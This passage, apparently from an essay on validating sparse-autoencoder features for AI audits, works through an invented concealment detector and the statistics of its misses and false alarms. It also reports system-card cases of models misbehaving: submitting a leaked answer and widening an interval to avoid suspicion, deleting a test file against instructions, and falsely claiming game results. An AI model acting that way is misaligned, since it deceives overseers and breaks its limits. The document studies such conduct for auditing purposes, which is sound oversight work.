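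Now suppose the auditor patches along the direction $f = (0.71, 0.71)$, which lies halfway between the two coordinates. The component along $f$ is 0.71 in the concealing run and −0.71 in the disclosing run, so the patch adds $1.41f$, or $(1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model leaves out the recall. The direction appears to represent concealment, although patching either coordinate alone would have had no effect. It combines a part that differs between the runs but is ignored by later layers with a dormant part that can change the output. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in real language models, in tasks that involved identifying a person in a sentence and recalling facts. A search for the direction with the strongest patching effect is especially likely to produce this illusion, because it favors directions that combine two such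 parts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition can reject good explanations. They attributed the examples from real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is a good reason not to discard a candidate automatically, but the check is still useful. Where the next step in the model is a single matrix, the auditor can split the direction into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output, then patch only the second part. In the example, this removes the effect. At most layers, many later components read the activation, so every part of the direction may affect at least one of them. The Mahalanobis distance can help there, because a coordinate that normally stays near zero has almost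 no variance, so moving it to 1 gives a very large distance.

### A minimum design for the concealment candidate

There is no agreed standard for these experiments. The proposed design below combines the controls from the studies above, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Choose the outcome.** The main outcome is the share of replies that leave out the recall, excluding unreadable replies, which the auditor counts separately. A second outcome is whether the reply leaves out a harmless fact from the same document, such as the heater's weight, when the customer asks for it. The person or model scoring the replies shouldn't know which intervention produced them.
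2. **Check the code.** Patching an activation back into the run it came from should change nothing.
3. **Run a positive control.** The auditor takes the average activation when the prompt forbids mentioning the recall and subtracts the average when the prompt requires it. Adding this direction should make the model leave out the recall more often. If it does and the test doesn't register the change, the test is too insensitive. If the direction doesn't have its intended effect, the auditor needs another control.
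4. **Collect comparisons.** These are 20 features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly as the candidate, and 20 random directions shaped like the activations. The auditor changes the activations by the same amount in every case.
5. **Run a dose series.** A dose of 1 is the candidate's typical strength in naturally concealing replies. The auditor also tries doses of 0.5, 2 and 4.
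6. **Ablate the candidate and its family.** The auditor uses scenarios in which the model normally conceals something for ablation, and scenarios in which it normally discloses it for steering.

The dose series might give these invented results for steering:

| Dose | Candidate: recall left out | Matched features: recall left out | Random directions: recall left out | Candidate: unreadable replies |
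|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 81% | 84% | 74% |

In this illustrative example, the percentages for omitted recalls include unreadable replies. At a dose of 4, almost any direction seems to have a huge effect because it breaks the model, so a test at that dose alone wouldn't support the candidate. The evidence for the candidate is the steady rise at doses of 0.5 and 1, where the comparisons barely change and the replies remain readable.

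With 41 directions, four doses and 100 scenarios, the series takes 16,400 replies. The auditor can run the series on the naming text, choose one dose, and use only that dose on the sealed test text. The plan should require the candidate to have a larger effect than all 20 matched features. A meaningless candidate would pass this test about once in 21 tries, if it is as likely as any of the matched features to have the largest effect.

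The candidate should also affect concealment more than it affects omissions in general. To test this, the auditor can adapt the specificity score by replacing the two losses with the changes in the two omission rates. Suppose ablation reduces omissions of the recall by 30 percentage points and omissions of the heater's weight by 4, and the standard error of the difference across scenarios is 7 points. The score is $(30 - 4)/7$, or about 3.7, which is well above 1.96. If both rates fell by 30 points, the feature would more likely control how much detail the model gives.

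Ablation and steering may disagree, and each combination suggests a different next step:

| Ablation | Steering | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less concealment | More concealment | The feature contributes to concealment | Repeat on new kinds of concealment |
| No change | More concealment | A backup pathway, or an effect that steering created | Ablate the whole family and check the distance |
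| Less concealment | No change | The feature works only with others, or ablation did other damage | Patch the feature between matched prompts |
| No change | No change | The feature registers concealment without causing it, or the test is too weak | Check the positive control |

If the positive control works and neither intervention has an effect, even when applied to the whole family, the auditor should withdraw the claim that the feature contributes to concealment. The auditor can still claim that the feature's activity indicates concealment, because a feature can detect a behaviour without causing it.

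## Measuring how often the feature misses or misfires

A feature that only registers concealment is useful as a detector if it rarely misses and rarely gives false alarms. Under the example plan, it had to detect at least 70% of concealing replies and wrongly flag at most 2% of honest ones. Whether such limits are good enough depends on how rare concealment is in the audited material and how closely the test text resembles that material.

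### When most alarms are false

A feature flags a conversation when its activity exceeds the threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of concealing conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest conversations that it doesn't flag. Its positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged conversations that conceal something.

Suppose a feature has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the model conceals something in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the auditor would expect these results:

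| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations conceal anything, so the feature is right about 8% of the time it fires. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $\pi$ the base rate (the share of conversations with concealment), the predictive value is

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

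On a test set with equal numbers of concealing and honest conversations, the same feature would be right 99% of the time it fired. When concealment is rare, perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 47%. But 200 honest test conversations are too few to reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99%, since even 99% specificity implies only about two false alarms.

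A predictive value of 8% can still be useful, because the auditor can read 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000 and find 90% of the concealment. But the auditor can't treat the number of flags as the number of concealing conversations. Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure either, because a feature that never fired would be correct in 99.9% of cases.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, build the base rate into the score they use to match features with labels. The usual F1 score combines sensitivity and precision. Their version weights each false positive as if the concept had a chosen base rate $\pi_0$ instead of its share $\pi$ of the test set:

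$$F1^c = \frac{2TP}{2TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. $\pi_0$ is set to 0.001, the same rate as in the example. With 200 concealing and 200 honest conversations, the example feature would have about 180 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 20 misses. Its ordinary F1 score is 0.94, but its calibrated score is only 0.15, because each false alarm counts 999 times.

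### A marker that works in one part of the brain

Tan and colleagues describe a similar problem with the gene *Lhx1*, which biologists have long used to identify Cajal-Retzius cells, a type of neuron, under the microscope. In a map of more than four million cells from the whole mouse brain, *Lhx1* is also active in many other cells. Most of the Cajal-Retzius cells that survive in adult mice are in the hippocampus, and *Lhx1* is a much better marker when researchers look only at cells from that region. The gene's activity in Cajal-Retzius cells is the same in both analyses, but the whole brain contains many more cells that can cause false alarms.

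A feature therefore needs testing in the setting where the auditor will use it. Suppose the concealment feature has a specificity of 99% in sales chats but only 90% in coding sessions, because it also responds when a coding assistant removes a password from a log. Its predictive value then falls from 8% to under 1%, even if it detects concealment equally well in both settings.

Error rates also have to be measured on the same unit the audit will flag, whether that is a single reply or a whole conversation. If the feature wrongly flags 1% of honest replies and the auditor flags any conversation with at least one flagged reply, an honest conversation of 20 replies has an 18% chance of a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

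### What the strongest examples leave out

As with the *Titanic* neuron, the passages that activate a feature most strongly show little about its weaker activity, where many false alarms may occur. They show nothing about misses, since a passage the feature missed can't be among those that activated it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. The feature's top passages may all be harmful requests, but that doesn't show that it responds to all harmful requests.

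Tests in which another model predicts the feature's activity from its description often include random passages on which the feature is inactive, but these passages rarely include a miss. If a concept occurs in 1 of 1,000 passages and the feature misses half of them, 100 random inactive passages have about a 5% chance of including a miss.

Reading a sample of unflagged conversations from the audit has the same weakness. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are concealing, so an auditor who read 1,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10. To measure sensitivity, the auditor needs a set of known cases chosen without looking at the feature.

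### Building a test set that can expose errors

The table shows one way to extend the heater scenario.

| Kind of text | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concealment | The reply praises the heater and leaves out the recall | Basic sensitivity |
| Paraphrase | The same reply in different words | Dependence on wording |
| Another language | The same conversation in French | Dependence on language |
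| Disguised concealment | The reply lists several minor safety warnings but leaves out the recall | Sensitivity when the reply looks candid |
| Near miss | The assistant openly refuses to discuss recalls, or counts the words in an article about a cover-up | Specificity in difficult cases |
| Ordinary honest replies | Replies from the setting the auditor will monitor | Specificity in use |

To make paraphrases, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) asked a language model to change a text's words and sentence structure but keep its meaning and approximate length, then reviewed the results by hand. That review is essential when the concept is concealment, because a paraphrase could accidentally include the fact that the original text left out.

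Translating the test texts can reveal that a feature is very narrow. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an SAE entry that detected mentions of living rooms in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5). On French translations of the same texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The entry did not respond to the French phrase at all, so a better description of it would be "the English words *living room*".

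*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) created near misses by finding words related to a concept that have another meaning, then asking a language model to use them in that other sense. For a concept such as river banks, this might produce a text about savings banks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built harder cases for detecting harmful intent. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and made other requests harmless by asking the model only to count their words or repeat them in capitals. They used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions for training and for the final test, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the ones it had seen.

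The auditor should report the results for each kind of text separately. If 80% of the concealing replies are in English and 20% in French, an overall sensitivity of 80% could mean 95% in English and 20% in French.

### How often features miss

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten similar ones, then counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

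To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, human judges compared some that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures and 83% of the activating passages indistinguishable from the feature's usual passages, so the misses seem genuine.

The test found low sensitivity in about 6% of interpretable features, but it probably understates the problem for an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. The new passages also imitated the feature's own examples, so a feature that responds only to concealed recalls could score 100% while missing every concealed price.

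Huang and colleagues studied TopK dictionaries, which score every entry and keep only the $k$ highest. An entry in such a dictionary can become inactive even if its own score doesn't change. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three highest scores are 3.0, 1.3 and 1.2, where 1.3 is the score for concealment. If a paraphrase raises the 1.2 to 1.4, the concealment entry becomes inactive.

They varied dictionary width and $k$ separately at one layer of GPT-2, training three dictionaries for each of nine combinations. They then measured how often an entry active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase. The table shows averages for rare entries, which they defined as those active 0.5–5% of the time.

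| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries ($k$ = 32, 64, 128) | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288 entries) | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Allowing more entries to be active improved reconstruction but made rare entries less reliable. Dictionary width made little difference. Common entries were much more stable than rare ones, with a sensitivity of about 96% in the largest dictionary. On a separate set of 1,712 pairs of texts, rare entries in that dictionary stayed active only 47% of the time. Further training to keep active entries ranked above their competitors raised that rate to 56%.

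The entries closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, while those furthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time. With a larger $k$, weaker activations count as active, which probably explains part of the decline. An auditor can avoid many of these unstable activations by setting the threshold well above the cutoff, but will then miss weak cases.

These percentages may not hold for a concealment feature. Huang and colleagues trained the dictionaries on single tokens but measured the entries on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text. The results also exclude the roughly 74% of live entries in the largest dictionary that were active less than 0.5% of the time, and a concealment feature could easily be one of them.

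The two studies also disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more entries were active. They used different texts and mostly different kinds of dictionary, and they didn't average the tokens, so any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Results also vary between models. In the largest dictionaries that Huang and colleagues trained for each model, rare entries stayed active 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 65% in Gemma-2-9B. An auditor therefore has to measure the particular feature's sensitivity.

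### Comparing the feature with a simple classifier

An auditor with labelled examples can also train a classifier directly on the activations. One simple method subtracts the average activation of the honest replies from that of the concealing replies and uses the difference as a direction. Another, a linear probe, learns a weight for each coordinate. Neither needs a dictionary, so they are good baselines for judging whether the feature is worth using as a detector.

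*AxBench* (Wu et al.) compared such methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. It took the concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, so it measured how well each feature detected what its own label described. The other methods learned from 144 labelled texts per concept.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 |
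| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 |

The large gap between the two SAE results suggests that many features had poor labels, and that the same dictionaries often contained a much better feature. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the better feature, so much of the test probably required detecting only vocabulary. Even the highest scores may be too low for a rare concept. If the scores of positive and negative examples followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would mean a sensitivity of only about 45% at a specificity of 99%, and an AUROC of 0.695 would mean about 5%.

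Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs more chances to succeed, using 113 datasets and letting SAE classifiers combine up to 128 entries. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options didn't improve the final result on average, even with very few training examples or very unequal groups. Ordinary classifiers also did better than SAE classifiers when some training labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

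In one exception, a single SAE entry that responded to ungrammatical sentences outperformed the ordinary classifier on sentences that the original dataset had apparently mislabelled. SAEs learn their directions without labels, so labelling errors can't distort the directions themselves.

Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe for harmful intent had an AUROC of 0.999 even on new datasets with new jailbreaks. Single SAE entries did worse, including on the training data. Combinations of about 20 entries fit the training data but didn't transfer as well as the probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. However, the SAE had already helped improve the probe by exposing a flaw in the data. One entry responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected such differences before the final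 comparison.

Later work is somewhat more favourable to SAEs, but mainly for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and steering with those features worked nearly as well as a standard finetuning method, though not as well as prompting. This supports the view that poor labels caused some of the earlier failures. For detecting deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used the original activations of Gemma-2-27B. The SAE classifiers were generally equal or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting where deception overlapped with other safety concerns, in which some SAE classifiers did better.

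The auditor should therefore train a simple classifier on the text used to name the feature and compare it with the feature on the test text. If the classifier is clearly better, it makes sense to use it for detection and keep the feature for exploration, since the feature can be used without knowing in advance what to look for. The classifier needs the same checks as the feature, since it can also learn the format of the examples instead of their content.

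### When the feature stays silent

Misses matter most when an auditor wants to report that a behaviour is absent. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game where lying about their secret role helped them win, and every model lied at least once. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation", taken from a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, were mostly inactive during the lies, although a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The study is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and a model might not represent bluffing in a game as deception. But an auditor who relied on the deception labels would have wrongly concluded that the model was honest.

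Silence does provide some evidence, and the calculation for a run of successful reruns can be adapted to show how much. If the feature never fires in $n$ independent replies, the highest firing rate $p$ still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the feature doesn't fire in any of 10,000 replies, the auditor can say that it fires in fewer than about 0.03% of replies. Concealment could be more common than that, because the feature may miss some cases. If the feature has sensitivity $s$, the upper limit on the rate of concealment is $3/(ns)$, where $n$ is the number of replies checked.

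| Sensitivity | Highest rate of concealment compatible with 10,000 silent replies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 330 |
| 1% | 1 in 33 |
| Unknown | No limit |

The sensitivity is an estimate too. If the feature detects 45 of 50 known cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty raises the upper limit from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 2,100.

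Only replies in which the model had something to conceal count towards $n$. If there are 300 of these among the 10,000 replies, the limit for them is about 1 in 90 at a sensitivity of 90%. Repeated samples from the same prompt also count for less than the same number of samples from different prompts.

It can be a warning sign if the feature flags no replies at all. A feature with a specificity of 99% should produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest replies. If it produces none, the most likely explanation is that something has changed since the test, such as the prompt template or the layer from which the software reads activations. Usually, the auditor will have some flagged replies to read. If none of them conceals anything, the same limits apply, as long as the auditor can recognise concealment when reading it.

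To check that the feature still works, the auditor can mix in 50 replies known to conceal something, in the same format as the rest of the material, and count how many the feature flags. This measures sensitivity in this setting, but only for the kinds of concealment among the 50. Absorption, for instance, could make the feature miss another kind entirely. If the known cases all involve product faults, the auditor can report a limit on how often the model conceals product faults, but not on how often it conceals prices or its own mistakes.

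## Deciding how much weight the feature can carry in an audit

Most candidates will pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a feature might detect concealed product faults well, miss most other concealment, and have an unknown error rate in coding sessions. Whether that is good enough depends on how the auditor plans to use it. Biologists have written some rules for a similar decision, whether to give a cluster an official name.

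### How a cluster becomes an official cell type

The Cell Ontology is a standard list of cell types that many databases use to label their cells. The December 2025 release had 3,228 terms, most of which it defines by traditional properties such as shape, location and function. Tan and colleagues also describe the criteria for admitting types that researchers recognise mainly by gene activity:

- The editors look for other kinds of evidence as well, such as location, shape or function, wherever possible.
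- The type has to appear in an atlas that combines data from several sources, or in several independent atlases.
- The research community has to agree on the reference data, usually through an official body such as the Human Cell Atlas.
- The editors treat every mapping, such as a match between a new type and a traditional one, as a hypothesis, and document the evidence so that users can judge it.

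None of these is a numerical cutoff, and "wherever possible" leaves a lot to judgment. Most of them have rough equivalents for features, though this is an inference. Interventions and the model's behaviour can provide other kinds of evidence, and retrained dictionaries and new prompt authors can take the place of several atlases. Community agreement is the hardest to transfer, because outsiders can rarely access a commercial model's activations.

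The ontology also records how good the evidence is. An entry for one of these types links to a specific version of the reference data. It lists marker genes with their species and tissue, and gives scores for how precisely and completely those genes identify the cells.

Names can mislead even when the data are good. Some neurons have "L4" in their names because biologists first described them in layer 4 of the cortex, but researchers have since used the name for similar cells in regions that have no layer 4. One solution being tried is to add "-like" to such names, although Tan and colleagues note that this doesn't match how biologists talk. "Concealment-like" would be just as clumsy for a feature, but it would remind readers that the name is based on a resemblance.

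The idea of a waiting list for new cell types goes back to Bakken, Cowell and colleagues (2017), in *Cell type discovery and representation in the era of high-content single cell phenotyping*. They asked whether a single report should be enough to admit a type. If not, they suggested, a "CL provisional ontology" could hold new types until someone validated them. Biologists later built a Provisional Cell Ontology for a somewhat different purpose, to hold types that depend on reference atlases. Most of them remain there because few reference datasets have been stable enough to support a permanent definition.

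Bakken and colleagues also had a problem that a register of features would share. They tried to match some blood cells from their own experiment to the ontology's CD14-positive monocyte. The markers they had measured fit the definition, but the definition also requires the absence of CD20, which they had not measured, so they couldn't confirm the match. A register should therefore list "not tested" separately from "passed". With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, "not tested" will be by far the most common entry.

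### Three uses and what each requires

The division below is a proposal, and neither field has adopted it. A feature can serve an audit in three ways:

- **Lead:** the feature tells the auditor which replies to read, and any finding rests on the replies themselves.
- **Support:** the feature adds to behavioural evidence that already points towards a conclusion.
- **Basis:** the conclusion would fall if the feature's label were wrong. A report that a model conceals nothing because the feature stayed silent is a typical example. Another is a claim that the model knew a statement was false when nothing in its text shows this.

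| Test | Lead | Support | Basis | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim and definition | Required | Required | Required | Every use |
| Shuffled labels | Required | Required | Required | Every use, unless the flagged replies keep containing real cases |
| Sealed test on new text | Optional | Required | Required | Support and basis |
| Other null candidates | Optional | Random directions | All kinds | Support and basis |
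| Fragments and mixtures | Optional | Mixtures | Both | Claims about the kinds it misses or confuses |
| Format, length and language | Optional | Required | Required | Support and basis, until the auditor renames and retests the feature |
| Retrained dictionaries | Optional | 9 runs | 59 runs | Basis, and support too if the family's subspace also fails to return |
| Other people's work | Optional | New prompt authors | New authors and a second team | The use that required it |
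| Ablation and steering | Optional | For causal claims | For causal claims | The causal claim |
| Error rates in the audited setting | Optional | False alarms | False alarms and misses | Support if false alarms are common, claims of absence if misses are |

The 59 runs are the most debatable requirement. They are necessary if the auditor wants to conclude that the feature is part of the model. If the auditor only needs a detector, its error rates matter more.

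A feature's value as support depends on how much more often it is active in concealing replies than in honest ones. If $s$ is its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity, a flag changes the odds of concealment as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{s}{1-c}$$

Suppose an evasive reply has left the auditor 30% sure that the model is concealing something, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the feature has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, finding it active multiplies the odds by 90 and makes the auditor 97% sure. But that specificity was measured on ordinary honest replies, and this reply is evasive. If the feature is active in 10% of honest but evasive replies, the multiplier is only 9, and the auditor should be 79% sure. Auditors could easily make this mistake, because the test on ordinary replies is the one most of them will have run.

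### How the bar moves with the stakes

Let $F$ be the cost of treating an honest reply as concealment, $M$ the cost of overlooking a concealing one, and $p$ the probability that the reply conceals something. Acting on the flag has an average cost of $(1-p)F$, and ignoring it has an average cost of $pM$. Acting is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If overlooking a concealing reply is 200 times as bad as reading an honest one unnecessarily, a flag is worth following when $p$ is above 0.5%. The detector in the earlier example was right about 8% of the time, which is well above that threshold. But suppose the auditor wants to state in the report that a particular reply conceals something, and a false accusation would be nine times as bad as leaving out a true one. Then $p$ must be above 90%, and the same flag falls far short. Nobody will know these ratios exactly, but rough estimates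 are often enough to tell the two situations apart.

Biologists also set a higher standard when the stakes are medical. Panina, Karagiannis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Cell Atlas and cell-type authentication for regenerative medicine*, note that turning stem cells into specific neurons to treat Parkinson's disease requires extremely precise markers. They describe a committee's proposal for "reference cell types". Experts would define each type by species, body system, source age and markers, add attributes such as function and shape, and keep the definitions up to date.

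The more harm a missed case could do, the less validation a feature needs before an auditor follows up its flags, and the more it needs before the auditor treats the absence of a flag as reassuring. If a missed case could be disastrous, the auditor should read what an untested feature flags but give no weight to the absence of a flag.

Standards this strict could discard useful early warnings. Features for rare and dangerous behaviour are the most likely to fail a retraining test for lack of data, and an audit before a release may last only days. I think this justifies a lower standard for leads, which is why they need only two quick tests, and for precautions that are easy to reverse. For example, a developer can reasonably delay a release for a week because of a feature whose evidence is too weak to include in the audit report.

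The objection is much weaker for conclusions. A false warning wastes reviewers' time, and a label can influence how they read a reply. A reviewer who knows that a "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a transcript may see manipulation in an ordinary file search. Auditors can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the labels from reviewers.

### The concealment candidate from start to finish

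All the results in this example are invented. An auditor examining a sales assistant before its release has found a dictionary entry that seems to respond to concealment. The auditor looks for related entries before running the null tests.

| Test | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | "The feature's activity suggests that the model is concealing a fact from the customer" | Continue at the interpretive level |
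| Fragments and mixtures | The entry covers mostly product faults, while two relatives cover prices and the model's own mistakes | Merge the three into a family |
| Shuffled labels | 2 of 999 shuffles did as well | Pass, with a p-value of 0.003 |
| Null candidates | The test accepted 3 of 100 random-model entries, 6 of 100 frozen-encoder entries and 4 of 100 random directions | Pass, since each is below 10 |
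| Format and content | Changing the content moved the flag rate by 58 percentage points, and changing the format moved it by 6 | Pass |
| Retraining | All three entries returned in 9 of 9 runs | Continue |
| Sealed test | The family flagged 207 of 300 concealing replies and 9 of 600 honest ones | Fail |

The plan required the family to detect at least 70% of concealing replies, and it detected 69%. It would be tempting to call that close enough, but the results for each kind of concealment show a real problem:

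| What the model concealed | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Product faults | 104 of 120 | 87% |
| Prices | 81 of 100 | 81% |
| Its own mistakes | 22 of 80 | 28% |

The auditor therefore narrows the claim to product faults and prices. The family detected 84% of those cases in the sealed test, but that result can't confirm the narrower claim because the auditor used the same replies to choose it. The auditor drops the entry for mistakes, resets the threshold on the naming text, and asks new authors to write fresh scenarios.

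| Test of the narrower claim | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New text by new authors | 164 of 200 concealing replies flagged (82%), and 12 of 1,000 honest ones (1.2%) | Pass |
| Honest but evasive replies | 9 of 100 flagged | Use this rate when the feature supports other evidence |
| Second team | Its own dictionary produced a family that detected 78% of the same cases | Pass |
| More retraining | Both remaining entries returned in 50 further runs | Pass, with a return rate of at least 95% |
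| Ablation | Omissions of faults and prices fell by 24 points and harmless omissions by 3, while none of 20 matched comparisons had an effect above 5 | The family contributes to concealment in these scenarios |
| Known cases mixed into the audit | 41 of 50 flagged | The detector still works in this setting |

The auditor then applies the family to 1,200 independent sales replies in which the model had a product fault or a price to disclose. The family flags 17 of them, close to the 14 false alarms expected from its error rate. The auditor reads all 17 and finds no concealment.

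If the sensitivity were exactly 82%, the upper limit on the rate of concealment would be $3/(1{,}200 \times 0.82)$, or about 1 in 330. The sensitivity is an estimate and could be as low as 76%. Allowing for both uncertainties raises the limit to about 1 in 240. The audit report may then print this sentence:

> We found no concealment in 1,200 sales replies where the model had a product fault or a price to disclose. With 95% confidence, the rate of concealment in such replies is at most about 1 in 240. Our tests detected only 28% of cases where the model hid its own mistakes, so we draw no conclusion about how often it does that.

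The audit report cannot state "The model does not conceal information from users", because that claim would cover a kind of concealment that the feature family usually misses, as well as settings such as coding where nobody has measured the family's errors. The entry for the model's own mistakes is still useful as a lead, because a flag from it may be worth reading even if the absence of a flag means little.

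### What published audits have reported

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data and did not find it.

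The planted objective gave the study a positive control for the whole audit, which ordinary audits lack. But all four teams examined the same model, so the study couldn't measure how often these methods would lead auditors to report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

Audits of released models have no such answer key. Developers publish these audits in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE features as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, shows in much more detail how the company used these features.

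Its monitoring of training is a good example of using features as leads. An automated pipeline picked features for a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, by comparing contrasting pairs of texts. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activity reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people then reviewed the most worrying groups. Features used this way need little individual validation, because a reviewer can check the transcript.

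In another case, features supported a transcript that was already incriminating on its own. The model had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search displayed the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

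Anthropic also ran causal tests, and one shows that an auditor can't infer the direction of a feature's effect from its label. In a transcript where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, adding an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the search less common, mostly because the model refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also made the search less common, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. The team suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it.

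The card's strongest controls concern evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic translated activations into sentences, as in its Opus 4.6 audit, and found signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of turns in its behavioural audits. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company, only seven showed unspoken awareness. The comparison is useful, but the audits also had higher stakes and different subjects, and the card says false readings may be more common in high-stakes conversations. A second detector agreed only weakly with the first. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly when the researchers suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness. They compared this with control directions from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

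The same card has a clear example of how the lack of an active feature can fail to show that a concept is absent. When the model deleted a test file against its instructions, the translated activations mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no dictionary feature for graders was active. Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

The card's section on internals doesn't report how often individual features missed known cases, whether they reappeared in a retrained dictionary, or how well meaningless features would have done in the same pipeline. Most of its analyses also used early versions of the model. These gaps matter little for the leads, but they matter more for statements about what the model knew, because those often depend on the labels.

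Such statements can become stronger in a summary. Anthropic reported that neither kind of internal evidence in the memory search clearly showed that the model knew its actions were wrong. In the summary of its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a different model and the evidence may well be better, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is.

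Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses translated activations instead of dictionary features. A Claude-based investigator looked for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote, mostly in early-version transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tool for running code, so we can tell the claim was false without looking at its activations. The evidence that the model knew it was inventing the result comes only from the translated activations, and the section reports no controls, error rates or causal tests for this part of the finding. A simple control would be to give the investigator similar transcripts in which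 the model did run the code, and count how often the translations still mention invention.

In these cards, Anthropic mostly uses internal evidence to find episodes or add detail to them, and bases much of its overall assessment on behaviour. That seems about right given the validation it reports. Claims about knowledge and intent need more validation.

### What to record and when to test again

A later auditor can't retest a feature without knowing exactly what it was. Panina and colleagues criticise one database of cell markers for leaving out where each marker came from, which makes the information impossible to verify. For a feature, the record should include:

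- the model version, layer, prompt template and software
- the dictionary's size, training text and random seed, along with the feature's direction and threshold
- the written claim, the definition of the concept, and who or what wrote the label
- the counts from every test, marked as passed, failed, void or not tested
- the permitted use, the setting it applies to, and the change that would end the permission

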